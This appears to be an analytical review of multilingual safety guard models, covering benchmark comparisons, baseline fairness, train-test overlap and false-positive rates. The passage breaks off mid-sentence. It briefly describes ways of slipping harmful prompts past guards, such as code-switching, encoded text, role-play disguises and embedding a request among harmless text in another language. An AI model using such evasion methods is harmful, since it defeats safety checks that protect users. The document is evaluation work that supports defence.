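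In unseen languages, CREST-Large lost about 4 points on the two sets that mix harmful and harmless prompts and 0.3 on the four harmful-only sets. One explanation is that it catches nearly as many harmful prompts in these languages but flags more harmless ones. Bansal and Mishra don't report the false-positive rates that would confirm or rule this out.

If half of the JailbreakBench behaviours are harmful, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of 66.7. CREST-Large scored only slightly higher on them in Thai, at 68.6. The smaller CREST-Base scored below that baseline, with 62.4 in Thai and 66.4 in Hausa.

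CREST-Base also did better on HarmBench in Javanese (91.48) than in English (80.89), catching about 84% of the harmful prompts in Javanese and 68% in English. It was trained on English and not on Javanese, so better understanding of Javanese is unlikely to be the reason. GPT-4.1 translated the prompts into Javanese and may have made some requests more explicit. CREST-Base might also flag Javanese text more readily, whether or not it is harmful. On Aegis 2.0, which includes harmless prompts, it scored 4 points lower in Javanese than in English, which fits this explanation better than the translation one.

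All the non-English tests are machine translations, so they may also keep English subjects and phrasing. Bansal and Mishra themselves link CREST's weaker results on a culturally specific dataset to its reliance on translation.

### The missing baselines

Bansal and Mishra tested only CREST on the 11 unseen languages, because most of the other guards don't officially support those languages. Scores from the other guards would still have been a useful baseline. If an English-only guard also scored around 80 in Hausa, CREST's 84 would be less impressive.

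French, Italian and Portuguese provide a partial test, because PolyGuard trained on them and CREST did not. CREST-Large averaged 85.8 across the three, about the same as the similarly sized PolyGuard Smol at 85.9, while Llama Guard 3 averaged 83.6. This is good evidence of transfer between well-resourced languages, especially since CREST's training included the closely related Spanish. It is weaker evidence of transfer to Hausa or Pashto. Other researchers can test CREST-Base in those languages, but Bansal and Mishra have not released CREST-Large.

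### Which languages transfer best?

Bansal and Mishra trained one guard on Hindi, one on Chinese and one on both to find out whether training on a language helps most with languages in the same group. They tested each guard in six languages from the Indic group and six from the East and Southeast Asian group. The table again separates the two mixed sets from the four harmful-only ones.

| Test languages | Training language | Average F1, all six sets | Two mixed sets | Four harmful-only sets |
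|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | Chinese | 82.68 | 75.7 | 86.2 |
| Indic | Hindi | 86.26 | 76.8 | 91.0 |
| Indic | Hindi and Chinese | 87.61 | 75.3 | 93.8 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Chinese | 85.83 | 79.2 | 89.2 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Hindi | 85.07 | 78.3 | 88.4 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Hindi and Chinese | 87.36 | 77.0 | 92.5 |

In the overall averages, training on a language from the same group helps, and training on both languages helps more. Hindi also seems to transfer to the other group better than Chinese does. Bansal and Mishra suggest that training on Hindi produces richer representations of meaning, but they don't test this.

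On the mixed sets, by contrast, training on a language from the same group changes the score by about 1 point in either direction, so Hindi has almost no special advantage. The guard trained on both languages has the lowest score in each group. Its higher overall average comes entirely from the harmful-only sets, where flagging more prompts can only raise the score.

In another experiment, Bansal and Mishra trained guards on Hindi, Kannada or Sindhi and tested them across 15 Indic languages. Guards trained on Hindi averaged 85.6, those trained on Kannada 84.8 and those trained on Sindhi 78.0. They also compared transfer from Hindi with direct training on the target language. In Assamese, direct training scored 84.7 and transfer from Hindi 83.9. In Sindhi, direct training scored 85.6 and transfer from Hindi 86.1.

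These are probably CREST's most useful results for developers, because they suggest that translating training data into every small language may help little. But the results of direct training depend on the quality of the Assamese and Sindhi translations, so better translations might give it a clearer advantage. The scores are again averages dominated by test sets that contain only harmful prompts.

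Bansal and Mishra also argue that CREST is more stable in languages written in the Latin alphabet. But CREST-Large averages 84.9 on the six unseen languages usually written in that alphabet, barely above its 84.6 on the other five.

### OmniGuard: reading the assistant's internal representations

CREST relies on an encoder that represents related languages similarly. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines et al., 2025) looked for the same property inside an assistant model. OmniGuard is a small classifier with no language model of its own. It takes as input the vectors an assistant computes while processing a prompt, so it is less separate from the assistant than most guards.

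The first step was to choose a layer of the assistant, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. Verma and colleagues gave it English sentences and their translations, averaged the vectors over each sentence, and scored every layer:

U-Score = average similarity of a sentence and its translation − average similarity of a sentence and the translation of a different sentence

A layer with a high score represents a sentence's meaning more than its language. Layer 57 of 81 scored highest for natural languages.

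They then trained a classifier with two hidden layers on vectors from layer 57. The data came from 2,800 Aegis prompts, half of them harmful, in 29 natural languages and eight artificial encodings of English. They held out another 24 natural languages and 12 encodings for testing.

The classifier's accuracy varied with the choice of layer. On four toxicity datasets, it averaged 73.4% with layer 57, 68.3% with layer 75, 64.4% with layer 10 and 59.1% with the last layer.

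### OmniGuard's lead on unseen languages

For a fairer comparison, Verma and colleagues fine-tuned PolyGuard on the same 37 languages and encodings used to train OmniGuard. On languages and encodings outside that set, OmniGuard averaged 81.9% accuracy and PolyGuard averaged 75.1%.

Five of the seven datasets in this comparison appear to contain only harmful prompts. A baseline that flagged almost nothing scored near zero on those five and about 50% on the other two. OmniGuard led by 10 points on the harmful-only datasets, but PolyGuard led by about 1 point on the two that are half harmless. OmniGuard clearly catches more harmful prompts in unseen languages, but it isn't clearly better at telling them from harmless ones.

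The artificial encodings also affect the average, since they make up a third of the unseen "languages". Verma and colleagues don't report them separately in this comparison, but they do for the main test, which covers both trained and unseen languages and uses PolyGuard without extra training. Accuracy on that test was as follows:

| Guard | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Encoded English |
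|---|---|---|---|
| OmniGuard | 88.3% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| PolyGuard | 94.5% | 79.2% | 21.3% |
| Aegis-Defensive | 88.1% | 76.3% | 83.2% |

Among natural languages, OmniGuard outperforms PolyGuard only on low-resource ones. Its largest lead over PolyGuard, by far, is on encoded English. Aegis-Defensive does better on encoded text than on low-resource languages, perhaps because it flags text it can't decode.

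The abstract reports an improvement of 11.57% over the strongest baseline. This matches OmniGuard's average lead over PolyGuard, in percentage points, across all 13 text datasets in the main test. But Aegis-Defensive has a higher average than PolyGuard on them, and OmniGuard leads Aegis-Defensive by only 5.1 points. On the six datasets that weren't translated for the study, OmniGuard leads PolyGuard by 3.2 points.

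One of those six is a Ukrainian toxicity dataset in which about half the examples are harmless. Neither OmniGuard nor PolyGuard had Ukrainian in its safety training, so the dataset tests both in a new natural language. PolyGuard scored 76.1%, OmniGuard 73.1% and Aegis-Defensive 68.0%.

OmniGuard's classifier adds only a fraction of a second if an operator already runs the 70-billion-parameter assistant, but it requires access to the assistant's internal vectors. Its accuracy also depends on how well the assistant handles a language. Verma and colleagues found that OmniGuard tended to be more accurate in languages where the same Llama model was better at classifying text as positive or negative.

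### Prompts that mix languages

A guard that can handle each language separately may still fail on a code-switched prompt, which mixes them. Kumar and colleagues tested guards on code-switched versions of MultiJail and Aegis. The table also gives the guards' scores on fully translated prompts. The MultiJail scores use the labels based on Llama Guard 3's instructions, and the DuoGuard row includes a correction.

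| Guard | MultiJail: English | MultiJail: translated | MultiJail: mixed | Aegis: English | Aegis: translated | Aegis: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 94.1 | 86.4 | 88.6 | 87.9 | 83.0 | 85.1 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 90.9 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.9 | 75.2 | 80.4 |
| Google | 83.1 | 80.9 | 82.2 | 74.5 | 73.6 | 72.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.7 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 67.4 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
| DuoGuard | 89.2 | 41.8 | 52.8 | 83.4 | 59.1 | 73.5 |
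| MD Judge | 91.2 | 38.5 | 50.0 | 83.0 | 42.5 | 74.1 |

Two of DuoGuard's scores in the published table have almost certainly been swapped. The table gives DuoGuard 89.18 and 52.82 on the English prompts under the two sets of labels, and 89.26 and 52.28 on the mixed-language prompts. No other guard's scores differ by much more than a point between the two sets of labels, and PolyGuard's main multilingual table lists DuoGuard's English MultiJail scores as 89.18 and 89.26. Bansal and Mishra's score of 53.1 for DuoGuard on the mixed prompts is further evidence that 52.82 and 89.26 were swapped. As printed, DuoGuard beats PolyGuard-Qwen in one of the mixed columns. After correcting the swap, DuoGuard loses about 36 points when languages are mixed.

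Mixing languages hurt most guards less than full translation did, probably because mixed prompts keep some English words. On MultiJail, 10 of the 11 systems that Kumar and colleagues tested scored higher on mixed prompts than on translated ones, and 10 did so on Aegis. MD Judge, which is weak outside English, scored 32 points higher on mixed Aegis prompts than on translated ones.

MrGuard and CREST also did well on mixed prompts, but their scores aren't comparable with these. Yang and colleagues made their own version of MultiJail that mixed English and one other language in each prompt. MrGuard scored 1.5 points lower than on English prompts, GuardReasoner 2.4, WildGuard 13.3 and the Aegis 2.0 guard 41.1. Bansal and Mishra used the same mixed MultiJail prompts as Kumar and colleagues but counted all of them as harmful. CREST-Base scored 93.2, CREST-Large 92.5 and PolyGuard-Qwen 90.6. Because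 the test had no harmless prompts, a guard that flags prompts just for mixing languages would also score well.

Some guards did far worse when a harmful request was surrounded by harmless text in another language. In Yang and colleagues' test on MultiJail, Llama Guard 3's F1 fell from 77.1 to 8.7, and it caught fewer than one in 20 prompts. MrGuard's F1 fell from 96.5 to 92.4. It fell more on XSafety, from 93.5 to 81.1, and the share of prompts MrGuard missed rose from about 12% to 32%.

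## Which baselines make a fair comparison?

A comparison between guard models is fair only if the baseline had a reasonable chance of doing well. The baseline should support the test's language, receive the test's harm policy, run at a similar operating point and do the task its developers built it for. It also shouldn't have been trained on the test data. Most published comparisons fail at least one of these conditions, and fixing a single failure can change which guard ranks first.

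### What each kind of baseline tests

| Baseline | Example | What beating it suggests | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only guard | WildGuard | Multilingual safety training helped | It may barely understand the test language |
| Multilingual guard | PolyGuard | The new guard improves on existing ones | Its languages and harm policy may differ |
| Commercial moderation service | Google's text moderation | The guard is better than a ready-made service | Nobody outside the company knows its training data |
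| General-purpose model with instructions | Llama 3.1 405B | Safety fine-tuning helped | It may be far larger, or refuse to answer |
| Translation, then an English guard | X-Guard | Reading the original language helped | The result depends on the translator |
| Simple rule | Flag every prompt | The guard can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones | On harmful-only tests, nothing can beat it |

It's easy to beat an English-only guard in languages it handles badly. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports that WildGuard has an F1 of 93.9 on RTP-LX in English and 17.3 in Arabic. A better control keeps the base model the same. Joshi and colleagues trained one version of CultureGuard on translations without cultural changes. This version has the same base model as Nemotron V2, Nvidia's English-trained guard, but averaged 81.7 across their tests, compared with 64.2 for Nemotron V2. Most of that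 gap probably comes from training in more languages.

Commercial services have a different problem, because researchers also use them to build tests. For *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) collected 18,134 Taiwanese prompts from chatbot logs and forum posts. They used scores from Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service to select low-risk prompts, and about 15,000 of the harmless prompts have no human label. Either service would have an advantage on this data, since the two services had already scored most of the harmless prompts as low-risk.

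### General-purpose models as guards

Joshi and colleagues also ran general-purpose models on CultureGuard's own test, giving them the same instructions as CultureGuard. The table shows some of these models' F1 scores, averaged over nine languages.

| Model | Parameters | Prompts | Responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CultureGuard | 8 billion | 85.15 | 85.48 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 7 billion | 84.94 | 80.41 |
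| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 84.60 | 83.56 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 70 billion | 83.55 | 82.14 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27 billion | 82.82 | 83.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 77.56 | 78.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 71.78 | 60.54 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 67.47 | 57.79 |

Llama 3.1 8B is the most informative baseline here because Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned CultureGuard from it. Fine-tuning added 7.6 points on prompts and 6.9 on responses, although this is CultureGuard's in-distribution test. Joshi and colleagues say that CultureGuard and PolyGuard substantially outperform general-purpose models, but CultureGuard leads Llama 3.1 405B by only 0.6 points on prompts. Its main advantage over that model is being about 50 times smaller.

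Llama 3.1 8B also beats Llama Guard 3, which Meta built from the same model. But the general-purpose models had CultureGuard's harm categories in their instructions, while Llama Guard 3 was probably using its own, so the result doesn't show that Meta's safety training made the model worse at detecting harm.

Whether a model writes out its reasoning can also change its score. Joshi and colleagues tested five general-purpose models and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 with reasoning on and off. Turning it on raised every model's score on prompts by 0.9 to 4 points and lowered every model's score on responses by 1.1 to 6.1 points.

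Some general-purpose models are hard to test fairly. Joshi and colleagues left out GPT-4o because its provider's safety filters blocked the test prompts. When Llama 3.1 405B refused to classify a text, they counted the refusal as an "unsafe" verdict. A refusal isn't a judgement under the test's policy, though an operator might also treat it as "unsafe". Qwen3-235B scored 83.98 on prompts, but it helped check the labels of the culturally adapted samples, so its score isn't fully independent.

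### Translating into English first

Instead of training a guard in many languages, an operator can translate every prompt into English and run an English guard. Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *X-Guard*, built a system that works this way:

1. A program detects the language.
2. A translation model, mBART-50, converts the text to English.
3. A guard with three billion parameters writes an assessment and a verdict.

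The researchers suspected that mBART-50 had seen little harmful text, so they fine-tuned it on a million translated examples, which also extended it to 132 languages.

X-Guard's main test used 500 responses from a model without safety restrictions, translated into 132 languages. It measures how well the system judges responses, not prompts. Accuracy was 97.2% in English and 70.4% across all the languages. Because the content was the same in every language, nearly all of the 27-point drop must come from the translation steps or from misidentified languages.

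Llama Guard 3 is a reasonable baseline in the seven non-English languages it supports. Across those languages, X-Guard averaged 77.8% and Llama Guard 3 averaged 79.3%. X-Guard did better in German, Hindi, Portuguese and Thai, and worse in French, Italian and Spanish. Its worst result was in French, where it scored 70.4% and Llama Guard 3 scored 87.2%. French is normally easy to translate into English, so this looks more like a weakness of X-Guard's translator than a limit of translating prompts into English.

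Results from Bansal and Mishra suggest that translation can work much better. They tested CREST on IndicSafe, a dataset written in Indic languages, and on English translations of the same texts. CREST-Large had an F1 of 81.8 on the originals and 84.9 on the translations. WalledGuard, an English-only guard of similar size, scored 88.1 on the translations, and PolyGuard-Qwen scored 91.4. On this dataset, translating the texts and using an English guard would have beaten using CREST on the originals. But F1 alone doesn't show whether translating would also have led to more false alarms, and one dataset isn't enough to determine which approach is better.

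Translation can also help when a prompt mixes languages, because the system can translate each part separately. Upadhayay and Behzadan wrote 100 prompts, half of them harmful, by placing one question between two safe questions and using several languages. X-Guard classified 83% of the prompts correctly, compared with 62% for Llama Guard 3. The test was small, but a 21-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

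### Giving the baseline the test's harm policy

In their 2024 suite, Yang and colleagues measured how much a baseline's score depends on the policy in its instructions. They ran four guards with the policy each had learned in training, then with the dataset's policy. Each cell gives the F1 scores in that order.

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation, English | OpenAI Moderation, other languages | RTP-LX, English | RTP-LX, other languages |
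|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis-Defensive | 66.75 → 69.33 | 56.40 → 60.66 | 86.89 → 85.63 | 86.59 → 88.28 |
| MD Judge | 76.80 → 80.59 | 67.03 → 63.56 | 92.13 → 92.91 | 43.14 → 50.19 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.88 → 81.31 | 73.54 → 77.99 | 40.33 → 53.26 | 35.80 → 51.75 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78.21 → 80.89 | 74.23 → 76.55 | 49.40 → 60.17 | 45.30 → 50.19 |

The dataset's policy raised 14 of the 16 scores. Llama Guard 2 gained the most, rising from 35.80 to 51.75 on the non-English part of RTP-LX. MD Judge fell from 67.03 to 63.56 on the translated OpenAI Moderation prompts, though the same policy raised its score in English.

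The change also affected the ranking. Llama Guard 3 beat Llama Guard 2 in all four columns when each used its own policy, but Llama Guard 2 won in three of them when both used the dataset's policy.

The gains on RTP-LX could come partly from more flagging, since most of its prompts are harmful. The gains of 2 to 5 points on OpenAI Moderation are better evidence, because false alarms lower the score there. Policy can't explain the largest gaps, because Llama Guard 2 was 37 points behind Aegis-Defensive outside English even with the RTP-LX policy. MD Judge and Llama Guard 3 both score 50.19 in the last column, so one entry may be a copying error.

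A policy mismatch can also make a lead look much bigger than it is. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* includes an in-house Chinese test of politically sensitive topics, one of the categories in Qwen3Guard's own policy. Qwen3Guard-8B scored 88.6 on the test's prompts, and the best of the other guards, PolyGuard-Qwen, scored 48.3. A guard that flagged every prompt would have scored 76. The test makes up a third of the report's Chinese prompt average, where Qwen3Guard-8B leads PolyGuard-Qwen by 16.7 points. Without this test, the lead shrinks to 4.9 points.

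### Choosing an operating point

Testers can run Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts its "controversial" verdicts as unsafe, or in loose mode, which counts them as safe. The Qwen team report an average of 90.0 on English prompts for the 8-billion-parameter model, but they use the higher-scoring mode for each of the seven datasets. The average is 86.2 with strict mode throughout and 86.3 with loose mode. PolyGuard-Qwen, which has no such modes, averaged 87.0.

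The Qwen team chose a mode for each dataset using the test scores, and the other guards had no equivalent adjustment. Choosing a mode per dataset is defensible, since an operator who knows how strict their own policy is would also choose one. But it would be fairer to choose the mode, or each baseline's threshold, on separate data.

The better mode depends on the benchmark. Qwen3Guard-8B does far better in strict mode on RTP-LX, but in a multilingual comparison in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), it averaged 87.1 in loose mode and 78.9 in strict mode.

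Testers can also set each guard's threshold to give the same FPR, then compare recall. They usually need to run the guards themselves to do this. *Gate AI* (2026), a developer's evaluation of detectors for prompt injection (hidden instructions meant to take over an application), found that competitors published FPR less often than any other measure.

### How current guards compare outside English

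The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* has one of the broadest multilingual comparisons, although Qwen3Guard's developers ran it. The table gives F1 on RTP-LX prompts, with one average for ten widely reported languages, including English, and another for 30 other languages. The last column covers the responses in PolyGuardPrompts.

| Guard | RTP-LX, ten main languages | RTP-LX, 30 other languages | PolyGuardPrompts responses |
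|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 88.4 | 83.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 63.3 | 43.9 | 77.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 87.6 | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 71.1 | 58.2 | 50.4 |
| Nemotron V2 | 63.7 | 35.7 | 69.5 |
| WildGuard | 63.3 | 37.5 | 63.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 48.3 | 46.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 38.6 | 42.7 | 53.4 |

In strict mode, Qwen3Guard-8B leads PolyGuard-Qwen by 0.8 points in the ten main languages and 5.3 in the others. PolyGuard's safety training covered at most eight of those 30 languages, so much of the lead comes from languages PolyGuard doesn't support. The lead matters to an operator who needs those languages, but it's weak evidence that Qwen3Guard learned more from its training data in the languages both support.

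RTP-LX also favours strict mode because it has few harmless prompts. A model that flagged every prompt would match Qwen3Guard-8B's overall average of 85.0 if 74% of the prompts counted as harmful, and the actual share is probably higher. On PolyGuardPrompts, which penalises false alarms more, PolyGuard-Qwen had the best prompt score in *PGuard*. The Qwen report's main tables give results for that test's responses but not its prompts.

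Llama Guard 4 is a weak baseline for text, despite being newer and larger than Llama Guard 3. It scored lower than Llama Guard 3 in both RTP-LX columns, on the PolyGuardPrompts responses, and on all eight test sets in Joshi and colleagues' comparison. In *Exstill*, it trailed a guard a third of its size by 13 to 15 points in English and by more in other languages. *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety evaluation of Arabic language models, describes Llama Guard 4 as a classifier for both text and images, so a text-only test covers only part of what Meta designed it to do.

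The results for Nvidia's newer guards are mixed. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) lists F1 scores on PolyGuardPrompts responses in 17 languages: 75.3 for Nemotron 3.5 Safety, 74.1 for PolyGuard-Qwen and 73.7 for Nemotron Safety 8B, which is probably the released version of CultureGuard. These scores don't measure how well the guards judge prompts. In *YuFeng-XGuard*, Nvidia's four-billion-parameter reasoning guard averaged 81.2, while the Qwen3Guard model of the same size averaged 86.8 in loose mode and 79.6 in strict mode.

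Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, compared several of these guards in partnership with Nvidia, but says it did the analysis independently. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* uses 7,232 prompts from WildGuard's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest, which contains harmless prompts that look dangerous. The Qwen report classes all three datasets as English, so the comparison doesn't test other languages. Most usefully, Artificial Analysis published the instructions it gave each guard. No guard received a dataset's own policy. Guards that need a policy got one written by Artificial Analysis, which was the same for all three datasets, and the others kept their built-in policies.

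### When a guard supports a language only in name

Qwen3Guard officially supports 119 languages and dialects, but its developers translated safety data into only 15 additional languages. In most of the rest, it relies on the base model's existing abilities. One guard may therefore list only languages in which it was trained to detect harm, while another also lists languages that its base model can process.

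A guard can also support a language but miss how people use it in a particular place. Chu and colleagues give the example of the Mandarin word *xífù*, which usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan and often means "wife" elsewhere. They made TWGuard by fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 on 16,267 of their Taiwanese prompts, which raised F1 by 28.9 points. TWGuard's FPR was also 3.7 percentage points (94.9%) lower than that of the strongest baseline, which implies an FPR of about 0.2%, compared with 3.9%.

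This comparison is good evidence that local training data helps, but it isn't a neutral ranking because the test prompts came from the same pool as TWGuard's training data.

### Wrong sizes and copied scores

Bansal and Mishra list PolyGuard-Qwen as having 2.5 billion parameters. They probably mistook the version number of its base model, Qwen2.5, for the parameter count. *SalamahBench* gives the base model as Qwen2.5-7B, and *HaloGuard 2.0* lists the guard at 7 billion parameters. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, lists the guard at 8 billion.

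Understating PolyGuard-Qwen's size makes CREST look less efficient than it is. PolyGuard-Qwen is more than 12 times as large as CREST-Large, not four or five times. On the six English tests, CREST-Large averaged 86.4 and PolyGuard-Qwen 88.9.

Errors also spread when researchers copy a baseline's scores instead of running it. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) reports RTP-LX scores for the 4B Qwen3Guard in strict mode that almost exactly match those the Qwen team published for the 8B version. It gives an average of 85.0, while the Qwen report gives 81.6 for the 4B model.

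### How training data overlaps with tests

Few large safety datasets are public, so developers often train on the same sources that supply the tests. PolyGuard's training data and PolyGuardPrompts both come largely from WildGuardMix. Upadhayay and Behzadan included examples from the XSTest test set in X-Guard's data, so XSTest would no longer be a clean test for X-Guard.

Training on data from the same source as a test helps a guard score higher on it, even if the guard never sees the test items. In the Qwen report, WildGuard scored 88.9 on its own test and Nemotron V2 scored 81.6. On Aegis 2.0, the source of Nemotron V2's training data, Nemotron V2 scored 86.8 and WildGuard scored 80.7. By the calculation used earlier for PolyGuard and CultureGuard, a guard gains about 6.7 points on its own test. This gain includes any benefit from learning the dataset's policy and style, so it isn't a measure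 of memorisation.

Translation can hide direct overlap between the training and test data, because a search for identical text won't match a Thai test prompt to its English original. The base model's pretraining data may also include public tests. *Gate AI* says that public prompt-injection datasets almost certainly appear in the pretraining data of modern models, including the models behind its own system and its competitors. The paper doesn't measure how much this raises scores.

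### What happens with newly written prompts

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten guards on public prompts and on 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest gap, at 6.5 points. Young suggests that the guards' training data may have included the public prompts.

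But the new prompts also differ in other ways. Many disguise a harmful request as business or research work, while much of the public data consists of older jailbreaks. All but 10 of the new prompts are harmful, while the public group of 1,300 appears to include about 500 harmless ones. A guard that flagged nothing would therefore score about 38% on the public group and 7% on the new one, a 31-point drop without any memorisation. The exact counts are uncertain because the listed sources add up to 1,545 prompts, not the stated 1,445.

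Even so, Qwen3Guard caught only about a third of the new harmful prompts, a serious weakness whatever the cause. A small gap between the two groups isn't enough to recommend a guard either, since a guard that did equally badly on both would have no gap. Granite Guardian 3.2 sometimes answered harmful prompts instead of classifying them.

*GuardNet* (2026) reports an even larger drop. The detector protectai-v2 had a perfect F1 on a test that overlaps with public data and an F1 of zero on JailbreakBench's behaviours. *GuardNet* treats this as evidence of memorisation. But protectai-v2 detects prompt injection, and the JailbreakBench prompts are plain requests, half of them harmful, so the detector was also being tested on a task it wasn't designed for.

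Researchers could isolate the effect of overlap between training and test data by rewording each public prompt while keeping the request, disguise, language and label the same. If a guard did worse on the reworded prompts than guards that had never seen the originals did, memorisation would be a much more likely explanation.

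## Can a guard model match one that was trained for the test?

On PolyGuardPrompts, HaloGuard 1.0 scores about as well as the PolyGuard models, which Kumar and colleagues trained on data that matches the test. Astroware's model card, *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, reports an F1 on prompts of 88.0 for the larger version and 86.1 for the smaller, 0.8-billion-parameter version. PolyGuard-Qwen scored 87.1. However, HaloGuard flags many harmless prompts, and the smaller version flags about two-thirds of those in Hindi and Thai. All the HaloGuard results come from its developers, and some of the developers' claims about those results don't hold up.

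### How HaloGuard learned to separate topic from intent

HaloGuard's developers divided a written harm policy into 2,940 narrow topics and used language models to write prompts for each one. The dataset has about 1.26 million prompts, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to something harmful, and 17% are ordinary requests.

The developers paired harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same subject. For example, they might pair a request for the best accelerant to burn down a building with a question about how fire investigators detect accelerants. Both prompts mention accelerants, so the guard has to learn to recognize what the user wants to do. The developers also added disguises such as role-play and encoded text to both kinds of prompt, so that a disguise alone wouldn't signal harm.

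The developers first translated only the harmful prompts into other languages. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. To remove this shortcut, the developers translated both the harmful prompts and the harmless prompts paired with them into 46 languages.

The developers told the translation models to keep each prompt's tone, because translators tend to turn slang into formal prose. A second model checked that each harmful prompt's request stayed the same in translation. The developers turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba. In an Amharic trial, it had rejected 29 of 30 translations that their other checks found accurate.

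### How large is the lead over PolyGuard?

HaloGuard's 4B version leads PolyGuard-Qwen by 0.9 points, which is too little to show which guard is better, because PolyGuard-Qwen's own score on this test differs by more than that between evaluations. *HaloGuard 2.0* lists scores of 87.1 and 85.9 for PolyGuard-Qwen, from evaluations by different groups.

The comparison also depends on how the F1 scores are averaged. The 4B version of HaloGuard's 88.0 is an average of its F1 scores across languages. If every language has the same number of prompts, HaloGuard's published error rates imply a pooled F1, calculated over all the prompts together, of about 87.5 for the 4B version and 85.5 for the 0.8B version. Kumar and colleagues don't say which method they used. If they pooled the prompts, the 4B version's lead shrinks to about 0.4 points.

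The 0.8B version's result is more impressive for its size. It scores about the same as the 8-billion-parameter PolyGuard-Ministral, at 86.0, and 2.3 points higher than the 0.5-billion-parameter PolyGuard Smol. But HaloGuard uses a newer base model than PolyGuard Smol (Qwen3.5 rather than Qwen2.5), so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from HaloGuard's training data.

Other guards besides HaloGuard also come close. In the evaluation where PolyGuard-Qwen scored 85.9, Shieldstral, a guard with 3 billion parameters, scored 84.6, and Qwen3Guard-8B scored 84.3. These scores are only a rough guide, because that evaluation used a slightly different sample of the test and averaged Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes.

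### False alarms in Hindi and Thai

Astroware's model card for *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the smaller version, breaks the results down by language group, and the 4B card gives the same breakdown for both versions. The language counts below assume that these are PolyGuardPrompts results, which the averages support, as explained later.

| Group | Languages in the test | 0.8B: FPR | 0.8B: harmful prompts missed | 0.8B: F1 | 4B: FPR | 4B: harmful prompts missed | 4B: F1 |
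|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1 | 22.1% | 0.3% | 87.1 | 16.1% | 0.3% | 90.3 |
| European | 10 | 16.2% | 1.0% | 89.8 | 12.7% | 1.3% | 91.6 |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 3 | 22.5% | 1.4% | 86.4 | 17.6% | 1.9% | 88.6 |
| Arabic-script | 1 | 22.9% | 2.0% | 85.9 | 17.8% | 2.6% | 88.2 |
| Indic | 1 | 68.5% | 5.8% | 66.2 | 60.7% | 9.3% | 67.0 |
| Southeast Asian | 1 | 62.7% | 8.7% | 66.6 | 52.6% | 12.0% | 68.4 |

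Hindi is the only Indic language in PolyGuardPrompts, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one. The table has no results for about 30 of HaloGuard's 46 training languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Vietnamese.

The 0.8B version's F1 of 66.2 in Hindi is only about five points higher than the score from flagging every prompt, which would be about 61 because roughly 44% of the prompts are harmful. The model flags about 80% of the Hindi prompts, and nearly half of those flags are wrong. Its false-positive rate would probably be lower in ordinary chats, because many of the test's harmless prompts were written to look dangerous. Even so, it would often block Hindi speakers who ask legitimate questions about sensitive subjects.

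The average F1 mostly hides this problem. Without Hindi and Thai, the 0.8B version averages 88.7 and the 4B version 90.7. Kumar and colleagues report PolyGuard's F1 only for all 17 languages together, so it's unclear whether PolyGuard has the same weakness.

### Does the guard still react to non-Latin script?

HaloGuard's developers say that the script shortcut is reduced but not gone. They say false-positive rates in most language groups are four to five times the English rate, but the English rate they use, 4.3%, comes from a separate set of English benchmarks. On the test in the table, the 0.8B version's English false-positive rate is 22.1%.

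Compared with that figure, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic have almost the same false-positive rate as English, and the European languages have a lower one. Non-Latin script in general therefore no longer seems to raise the guard's score much, and the remaining problem is specific to Hindi and Thai.

The developers blame it on thin training data, saying that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the lowest shares of harmful prompts in the dataset. Their own figures contradict this:

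| Group | Share of training prompts that are harmful |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 25.4% |
| European | 26.7% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% |
| Indic | 28.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% |

The amount of data doesn't explain the problem either. If each group's prompts are spread evenly over its languages, an Indic language and a European one each have about 16,000. A shortage of harmful examples would also be more likely to make a guard miss harmful prompts than flag harmless ones.

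The explanation may have been written for different results. The 4B card still contains a paragraph about the 0.8B version, which misses 52.3% of harmful Indic prompts and 66.7% of harmful Southeast Asian ones but raises few false alarms. That paragraph attributes the misses to the low share of harmful prompts in the training data, which is at least a plausible cause.

The choice of translation model can't be the whole cause. The developers used one model for Hindi and Chinese and another for the Southeast Asian and European languages, yet false-positive rates differ widely within each pair. Poor translation in the test is also unlikely to explain the Hindi result, because Hindi had the highest translation score of the 16 languages in Kumar and colleagues' human check. Japanese had the lowest score, but its language group shows no comparable rise in false positives.

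### Two evaluations that are probably one

The developers present the language-group table as an internal evaluation, separate from PolyGuardPrompts. The 0.8B version averages 86.1 on both tests, which they call reassuring because the tests use different English prompts.

However, the table's averages match what PolyGuardPrompts would produce. With each group weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, the 0.8B version's average F1 is

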